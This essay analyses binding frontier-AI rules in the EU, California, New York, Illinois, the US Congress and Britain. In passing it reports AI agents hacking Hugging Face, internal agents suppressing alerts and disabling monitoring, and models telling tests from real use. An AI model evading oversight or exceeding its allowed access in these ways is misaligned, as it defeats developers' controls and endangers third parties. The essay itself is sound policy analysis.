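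The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly reports to the company's directors.

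This may prove to be one of the more useful parts of SB 53, because the people who were supposed to run a test know when a company has skipped it, which outsiders can't easily see.

### Would SB 53 have covered the incidents of 2026?

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

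- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception doesn't count.

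Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

As far as anyone knows, the Hugging Face intrusion killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so it could only qualify as the fourth kind of incident. That would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether their actions showed a materially greater chance of catastrophe. A lawyer could probably argue either side. OpenAI's later discovery that its internal agents could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring looks closer to the definition. The company disclosed this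 in early October, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Even where California's law applies, it might not speed up disclosure. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion two days after it noticed suspicious activity, well within the law's 15-day deadline. Other disclosures were slow mostly because the company hadn't yet found the incidents, and the 15 days begin only when it does. Most of those smaller incidents probably also fell outside the law's definition.

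The public would also learn less from the reports required by law than it has from the voluntary ones. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that combines the information and removes the names. Officials will be able to compare facts across companies, but journalists and researchers will still depend largely on what companies choose to publish.

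Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, share some of this concern. They see SB 53 chiefly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and call it a "critical first step". They think California still needs to make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. They also point to early practical choices for officials, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to pick out the incident reports that matter. One co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so they know the subject well, but some now have a stake in how the law turns out.

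SB 53 gives no office the job of approving frameworks, which makes it hard to settle how detailed they must be. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish a "compliant document", and could perhaps argue that a very thin framework isn't one. But the law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and a court might find that a vague description is enough. The legislators wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

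### New York: a regulator with power to write rules

New York's RAISE Act began as a separate bill but became much more like California's SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that the text imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature on amendments to align it with SB 53, and she signed them in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

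Large developers will have the same basic duty as in California, to publish a framework and comply with it. The law firm Davis Polk sets out the main differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, although both laws define an incident the same way. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law has no whistleblower protections.

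New York also gives its regulator more information and funding. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers, will receive the incident reports and review companies' assessments of risk from internal use. Large developers must file their ownership and contact details with the department and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. A company that doesn't file or pay faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, a negligible amount for these companies.

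The most important difference may be that the department can write further regulations after publishing a draft and inviting comments. If frameworks turn out to be too vague to enforce, New York might be able to fix this without a new statute, depending on how far the department's authority goes. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power to accept certain federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's own. New York's approach makes sense if nobody yet knows what a good framework should contain, but it means companies can't tell from the statute alone what they will have to do in a few years.

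### Illinois: an outside auditor every year

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Like the California and New York laws, it requires frameworks and incident reports. It also copies large parts of California's text, including the whistleblower rules that New York left out. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three laws look like a deliberately coordinated set, with transparency from California, incident reporting and an oversight office from New York, and audits from Illinois. The laws do fit together, but they overlap more than this division implies.

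The audit is a new legal requirement. New York's legislature had passed a similar one, but it was dropped during negotiations that *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes as heavily influenced by industry. The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes both the framework and the audit compulsory for large developers from 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies to it.

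Each year the company must hire an independent auditor with experience of using experts in frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays for the audit, but may not make the payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the premises and take no copies.

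The auditor must then report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material departures from the rules and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also explain its method, disclose conflicts of interest and name the people involved, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

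Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes these as safety audits of frontier models, but the auditor doesn't have to test a model. The auditor checks whether the company met the requirements of one section of the law, which include following the company's own framework. A company with high thresholds and weak safeguards could pass every year as long as it followed that framework. The audit doesn't cover the separate sections on reporting incidents to the state and on whistleblowers.

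The law firm Akerman compares the approach to American securities law, which makes companies disclose the facts and lets investors judge them. Illinois similarly takes no position on which models are acceptable. One weakness of this approach is that investors who dislike what they read can sell their shares, but someone whose data an agent might steal can do little with an audit report beyond perhaps complaining to a legislator.

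A more practical objection is that there may be nobody to carry out the audits. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) argued before the bill became law that no infrastructure existed anywhere to conduct them credibly. The 2028 start date gives companies and auditors about eighteen months from the signing to prepare. The Illinois audit only checks whether a company followed a written procedure, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe but also less useful.

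Illinois also prevented a weaker federal standard from replacing its audit requirement. Under all three state laws, companies may be able to satisfy certain state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but the Illinois agency can accept a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits. This condition would not preserve the audit requirement if a federal law displaced the state laws entirely.

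### One broken promise in four places

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to test every new model for hacking ability before release, and to hold back any model above a stated threshold until it has added safeguards. The company then falls behind schedule, skips the test and releases the model. Under the Seoul commitments, it would face criticism if people learned it had skipped the test. The table shows what the laws provide for in this case.

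| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Outside check | The Commission can evaluate the model | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
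| Can the authority use this law to take the model off the market? | Yes | No | No, the law provides only for financial penalties | No |

In Europe, the Commission could ask for the test results and, if there were none, test the model itself. It could then ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company if failing to run the test breached Article 55.

If a company skipped a test that its framework required, California's Attorney General could sue it for up to $1 million under SB 53. Publishing a summary that falsely implied the company ran the test would be a second violation. But SB 53 doesn't let the Attorney General stop the company from selling the model. Repeated violations cost more in New York and Illinois, where the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Ten violations could cost up to $28 million there, compared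 with $10 million in California. However, California's law doesn't specify whether skipping the same test on five models is one violation or five.

The Attorney General would first have to find out that the hacking test was missing. SB 53 requires the company to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, so an alert reader might notice the omission, but a vague summary could hide it. The audit's main value is probably that, from 2028, an Illinois auditor with access to the company's records would be much more likely to notice the omission and would have to describe it in a public report, subject to redactions.

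If the company rewrites its framework so that it no longer has to do the test, California and Illinois require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, the laws would let it drop the test, release the model the next day and tell the public nearly a month later. They don't require a copy showing what changed, so some of the silent revisions that Zhu found in companies' voluntary frameworks might continue under one general justification. But a company that makes a material change without giving a reason is now breaking the law, and an authority can act on it.

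Making a framework binding also gives the company's lawyers a reason to put less in it. A company that writes "we will test every model for hacking ability" can be penalized if it doesn't, while one that writes "we consider appropriate tests" almost certainly can't be. The state laws let the company decide how much risk is too much, and they don't stop it from keeping its ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy and publishing a more cautious framework for legal purposes. This is less of a problem in the EU, because its code specifies much of what a framework must contain and Article 55 applies whatever the company writes.

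### The first big case relies on older law

California has moved fastest on enforcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other incidents. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he argued that developers are legally responsible for preventing their models from carrying out cyberattacks, even during testing. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

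California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These are old legal claims that apply to all kinds of businesses.

A state might have good reasons to choose the older laws. A nuisance claim doesn't require anyone to have died, or the agents' behaviour to fit one of SB 53's four kinds of incident. The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reports, while SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty in a case like this. The legislators allowed for this choice by making the new duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

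Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety and security were deceptive. If a court agrees, voluntary promises already had more legal force in California than they seemed to, including promises that a company never put in its SB 53 framework. Companies could respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer of them.

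## Why have Washington and London not passed binding rules for frontier AI?

In Washington, the main obstacles are a president who prefers voluntary commitments and a dispute over whether a federal law should displace state laws. Several frontier AI bills are before Congress, and leading companies have asked for a national law. Britain's governing party promised binding rules in 2024, and the government has enough votes in Parliament to pass them, but in September 2026 it still had no frontier AI bill on its list of bills.

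### What six companies signed in September

At the end of September 2026, as California was serving its subpoena on OpenAI, President Trump gave a lunch for nearly two dozen technology executives. Afterwards he and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The text describes four "layers of controls and audits" for each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

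1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
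4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies compares it with those agreements, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The former official thinks any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. That is slightly harsh, since the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing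 this", whether or not a law requires it, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But a company committed to "robust" controls can still decide what counts as robust.

The administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026 the companies should form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" for a board committee to meet and review compliance. The Accord is still nonbinding, as Semafor noted in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline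 faces no penalty.

The auditor is due a month before the standards, which could work well if the auditor helps write them. Otherwise, the auditor will start work with no agreed standards to check the controls against. None of the dates is a deadline for finishing an audit.

### Has the Accord fixed the faults of 2023?

Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 commitments were vague, that some did not fit the companies making them, and that outsiders could verify too little. Of these three problems, the Accord handles the second best. In 2023, companies that made no audio or image models promised to mark AI-generated sound and images. Nvidia is known mainly for its chips, but the Accord's other five signatories develop advanced general-purpose models, and all four layers apply to that work. The Accord also covers models during training, when some of this year's incidents began. Amazon and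 Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the Accord, although Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Amazon's founder and representatives of Microsoft were at the White House that day.

The wording is no clearer than before, and the Accord is less detailed than the 2023 text. The December dates will at least let people ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but they won't help anyone judge whether its controls are any good.

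Public verification may have got worse, because companies promised in 2023 to report publicly on their models and the Accord's signatories made no such promise. National Law Review notes that the companies don't have to publish their audits, and that the Accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for the auditors, whom the government will neither select nor approve. The board committee doesn't have to take any specific action when an auditor finds a serious danger. A company could therefore receive a damning report and tell the public only that an audit had taken place.

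Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, credits the Accord with one advance, the companies' agreement to embed outside experts in their development process. The Accord's text does not commit them to this. Amodei made that offer separately in September, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

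Londoño, of the Cato Institute, sees the Accord favourably, as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. One good reason for this optimism, given in the National Law Review's commentary, is that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay relevant longer than a rule about how to build a model. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For now Wheeler's objection is stronger, because a company that wants an easy audit can ask for a narrow one. Londoño's reading would be more convincing if the companies' shared standards proved demanding and were public.

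### Why the administration prefers promises

Ben Buchanan helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic. He told Sanger that Biden's officials knew promises alone would not be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order. The order created a small unit in the Commerce Department to write standards and test models before release. Trump overrode the order. The unit has since been renamed, and Sanger calls it "a bit player" in the current debates.

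The administration's basic position is that companies are responsible for policing themselves. It also worries about losing America's lead over China, and its officials have distrusted outside safety reviewers. Many of these reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good and often favour slowing AI down. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that these ties had risked making outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump, so the Accord's third layer is a real change of position.

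Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. His objection, according to AI Central's newsletter essay *Incumbent Advantage*, is that the companies' safety campaign is a way to lock out competitors by raising compliance costs.

Distrust of the reviewers and of the big companies' motives is a good reason to take care over who writes the rules and who checks compliance. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, since Congress could exempt small firms and let the government approve the evaluators.

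Federal officials have also gone beyond self-policing, using powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. Earlier in the year, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic disable a model. The day after the Accord was signed, the FTC revealed that it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others had contained their agents and disclosed incidents.

The White House does support some federal legislation on AI. In March it published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would also address its complaints about state laws.

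### The proposals in Congress

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys many bills. The table shows five that would directly affect frontier developers or their agents, including the proposal MeriTalk described for government review before release.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits, incident reports and safety assessments; let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work in an emergency |
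| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (Democrat) | Give the National Security Agency time to evaluate a model before release |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | Require companies to be able to shut systems down; let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophic incidents |
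| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists |

The Sanders and Casar bill could cover more than its title implies, because its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to gain unauthorised access to secured systems and to accelerate AI research. OpenAI's agents arguably showed the first ability at Hugging Face, though the bill has other criteria.

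The Frontier Act is the most developed of the bipartisan bills on model safety. Its duties would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold California uses. When Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

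Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would require more kinds of incident to be reported. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems build their successors mostly without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

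She would still need Republican votes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and from January will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but under current rules the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which would require up to 31 House Republicans and up to 11 Senate Republicans.

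The election may have brought some of those votes closer. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Someone who opposes a nearby data centre may not care much about audits of frontier models. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

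### The bill Anthropic wrote

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that puts into statutory language a framework it published in June. The draft is early and private. Politico first reported it, and the best public account is *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts. Under the framework, the rules apply to a company that trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. California's heaviest duties depend on revenue, so they could miss a rich laboratory that builds a dangerous model before it has sold anything. The spending test is a way to cover such a company.

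Much of the draft resembles the state laws. Developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's draft sets rules for outside evaluators that are stricter than anything in the Accord. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review both the developer and its models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours. In Illinois, the auditor reports to the company, which then publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would warn the government directly, so the company could not delay the warning while deciding what to redact.

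The government could then try to block the model's release or use, but only if three conditions were met:

- the risk is foreseeable and near-term;
- it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage;
- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Under the Frontier Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could issue the emergency order personally.

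Both designs have drawbacks. A judge protects a company from a secretary who acts on a political grudge or misreads the evidence, but judges take time, and few know how to read a model evaluation. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 without first going to court, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in making that harder to repeat.

Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The power might still have applied to them, because the test concerns what a model threatens to do next. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the department could have argued that agents able to break into one company might soon do far worse at another. It would have had to show a judge that this was a near-term risk on an enormous scale, and on the public evidence it would probably have failed. The draft aims to prevent catastrophes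 that experts can foresee, and relies on disclosure for anything smaller.

### Why would companies ask for regulation?

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has asked for binding rules. Reuters reported that the company called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, and the following week Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI was backing the Frontier Act. Sam Altman, its chief executive, welcomed a federal framework but said the company didn't need to wait for one before addressing safety.

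The companies may sincerely want binding rules. Some of the people running them have worried about catastrophic AI for years, and the summer's incidents gave them new reasons to worry. Anthropic's draft would also put real burdens on Anthropic, including evaluators with a duty to report it to the government. But sincere proposals may still be unworkable. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a federal blueprint published in June and hosted on OpenAI's website because its most important requirements, such as severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depended on earlier steps that it did not set out. A law like that could take years to have any effect, even if the companies supporting it are sincere.

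A second explanation, which requires no special goodwill, is that the companies want a law that would hold back their rivals as well as themselves. Amodei has called for government help in setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes falling behind a rival more expensive.

AI Central argues, less charitably, that if Congress codifies the four layers of the Accord, six companies will have written rules they already follow, and their smaller competitors will pay to catch up. That could well happen to a mid-sized developer. The argument is less convincing for start-ups, since both Anthropic's proposed thresholds and the Frontier Act's would exempt nearly all of them. AI Central also observes that the Accord demands less than its signatories had been asking for in public. That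 might mean the companies were never serious, or that the president would not sign anything stronger.

The third explanation is that a federal law would free companies from state laws. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those three subjects cover most of what California, New York and Illinois require. Companies had been complaining about state laws long before the Hugging Face intrusion.

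Companies' responses to Trahan's rewrite of the Frontier Act could help separate these motives. OpenAI backed the bill when it would have stopped states from adding certain duties, but the new version would leave stricter state laws in place. If OpenAI and other companies support that version too, getting rid of state law can't have been their main aim, but if their enthusiasm fades, it probably was. On 30 November, eleven days after Trahan published the change, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their call for tighter rules, but that general appeal doesn't show what they think of leaving stricter state laws in place.

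### Which law gives way?

A dispute over pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has blocked a national AI law for more than a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the dispute to July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department team solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

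The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no power to cancel state laws this way. It made the same objection to a draft FTC policy statement under which federal regulation would override some conflicting state laws. The order can still have practical effects. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled.

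One argument for a single national standard is that companies would otherwise have to comply with many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131 passed. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, worries that states will define the same products differently and that small businesses will withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. The association also estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that (roughly 94%) is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which depends on the association's own assumption that state laws are holding adoption back.

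The argument is much weaker for frontier AI. Most of those 131 laws do not concern frontier AI, and the three main state laws on frontier developers copy large parts of one another. The companies that must follow these three laws can also most easily afford lawyers.

State legislators have the opposite worry. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objects to the three-year pre-emption in the proposed Frontier Act because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States passed the rules that exist while Congress passed none, so a weak federal law that also blocked state rules could leave the country with less regulation than it has now.

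Trahan proposes "floor pre-emption", in which federal law replaces only the state laws that protect people less. If Congress gave developers seven days to report a serious incident, that deadline would replace California's 15 days but not New York's 72 hours. Under ordinary ceiling pre-emption, both states would have to accept seven days.

Real laws are harder to rank than this. New York's deadline for reporting a serious incident is short, but its definition of one is narrow. If Congress gave developers seven days but made them report many more incidents, people could reasonably disagree about which law protected the public better, and somebody would have to decide. The simplest solution is probably to compare the laws duty by duty and let a company follow the stricter version of each. But companies would still have to read several sets of rules, which they want to avoid, and Republicans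 who support a federal law mainly to get rid of the state ones would have little reason to vote for this version.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and won a large majority that July. In the King's Speech two weeks later, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and it listed no AI bill. In November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the planned law would make companies' existing voluntary commitments binding and make the country's AI Safety Institute independent.

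The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June 2025 it reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, which would delay it further. On 7 September 2026, after a summer of incidents, the government published an update on its AI work that listed no frontier AI bill.

A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Because the committee is concerned with severe risks to human rights, its bill would cover more than the most powerful models. That would help people harmed by biased or intrusive systems, whom a frontier law would do little to protect. But a broader bill also gives ministers more to argue about, as the copyright plan had already shown, and the committee cannot make the government introduce a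 bill.

The American position explains some of Britain's delay. Most frontier developers are American companies, so a British law would fall mainly on them, and a government that wants their investment and good relations with Trump has reasons to hesitate. Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is also far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart, in Sanger's judgement. A minister could sincerely think that expert testers matter more than a statute. But without a law, the institute can test companies' models only if they agree, and the companies whose models most need testing may refuse.

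Kyle's original plan would have dealt with this and could have fitted into a short bill. Parliament could turn the promises companies made at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, into legal duties and give the institute a right of access. It could do both without settling copyright or the other questions that have delayed the larger bill.

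## How detailed should binding rules be, and who should check compliance?

A short British bill that made the Seoul promises compulsory would still have to settle how specific its requirements should be. Principles-based regulation sets an outcome, such as keeping risk acceptable, and leaves the method to the firm, while rules-based regulation specifies what the firm must do or avoid. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a duty to drive at a reasonable speed with a limit of 70 miles per hour. Drivers can easily check whether they are under the limit, but 70 may be far too fast in fog.

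### One duty written both ways

Suppose legislators want companies to protect their model weights from theft. They could write either of these made-up duties:

- Principle: a frontier developer must keep its model weights secure against the attackers likely to want them.
- Rule: a frontier developer must encrypt stored weights, give no more than 20 named employees access, have two of them approve any copy, and log every access.

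Suppose a thief bribes two of the 20 employees, who approve a copy and hand it over. The company followed the rule, so it has broken no law. Under the principle, a regulator could argue that a company with something so valuable should have expected bribery. But the company would find out only afterwards what the law had required.

If instead the company gives access to 25 carefully supervised employees and nobody steals anything, it breaks the rule and probably satisfies the principle.

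| | Principle | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The company can't be sure what "secure" means until a regulator or court decides | The company can check itself against a list |
| Adaptability | The duty covers new kinds of attack without an amendment | Someone has to amend the list when attackers change their methods |
| Evasion | The company can take a convenient view of who is "likely" to attack | The company can meet every item and ignore what the list leaves out |
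| Cost of enforcement | High, because officials must judge the company's security as a whole | Low, because an inspector can count names and read logs |
| Expertise | Officials need it when they judge a company's choices | Officials need it before they write the list |

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at one level of its policy. The principle would have left Anthropic free to argue that such insiders weren't a likely threat. If a rule had named them, Anthropic would have had to persuade the regulator to change the rule first.

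Rules are open to a different kind of evasion. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars cut their emissions only when software detected an official test. A law that prescribed one exact test for AI models could have a similar problem even if the company were honest, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

### Which duties can be specific now?

Schuett and colleagues place each duty separately on a spectrum from principles to rules. They would write a specific rule when people understand the risk, know which behaviour reduces it, and need legal certainty. A company whose interests differ from the public's needs either tighter rules or closer supervision. Whoever writes the detail should have the expertise and information to get it right, be able to update it quickly, and not serve the industry's interests.

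They applied these tests to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. The table gives their conclusions for six.

| Duty | How specific it can be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report on models and incidents | Quite specific | Officials know what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Let outsiders report ordinary software flaws | Relatively specific | Companies can copy established bug bounty schemes |
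| Secure model weights | In between | Security agencies know a lot about theft, but attacks on AI systems are new |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | General | The methods are immature, and developers know best how to draw out their own models' skills |
| Prevent misuse | General | The best techniques will probably change |
| Adopt a safety framework that keeps risk acceptable | General | Experts disagree about which safeguards are enough |

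A reporting deadline is the easiest duty to make precise, because it can be stated as a number, such as 72 hours or 15 days. Deciding which events trigger the deadline is harder, as California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident showed. Legislators could also require companies to list every change to their frameworks, as Zhu proposed, without needing expertise in biology or hacking.

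An acceptable level of risk is the hardest thing to specify in law. A legislature could say that a model must have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, but nobody could tell whether a company had met the standard. The law would look exact, but companies would still argue about how to calculate the risk. For now, it would be more useful to require each company to state the risk it accepts and defend its reasoning to someone with the power to disagree.

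Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting with high-level principles and adding specific rules where this is already possible. They think a law could be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments. Regulators and independent third parties would closely oversee how companies applied the principles, and governments would urgently hire people able to do this. As good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise, the law would move towards specific rules.

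Schuett and colleagues base this plan on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and information but can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, they assume that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

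Most of the assumptions have held up well since 2024, but the assumption that regulators can judge practices they couldn't have prescribed is doubtful. People can often recognise a bad bridge without being able to design a good one. However, a company that knows far more than its inspector may be able to make weak safeguards sound convincing.

### Do grave risks call for firm rules from the start?

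Someone worried about catastrophe may think this plan puts too much trust in companies. A company could misinterpret a principle once and cause irreversible harm before the regulator corrected the mistake.

Biosafety offers some support for this view. American guidance for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes sets out containment measures for each level of danger, including where to put hand-washing sinks. But the guidance drew on a good deal of knowledge about how to contain microbes. Anthropic borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from it, and then had trouble deciding which level its models had reached.

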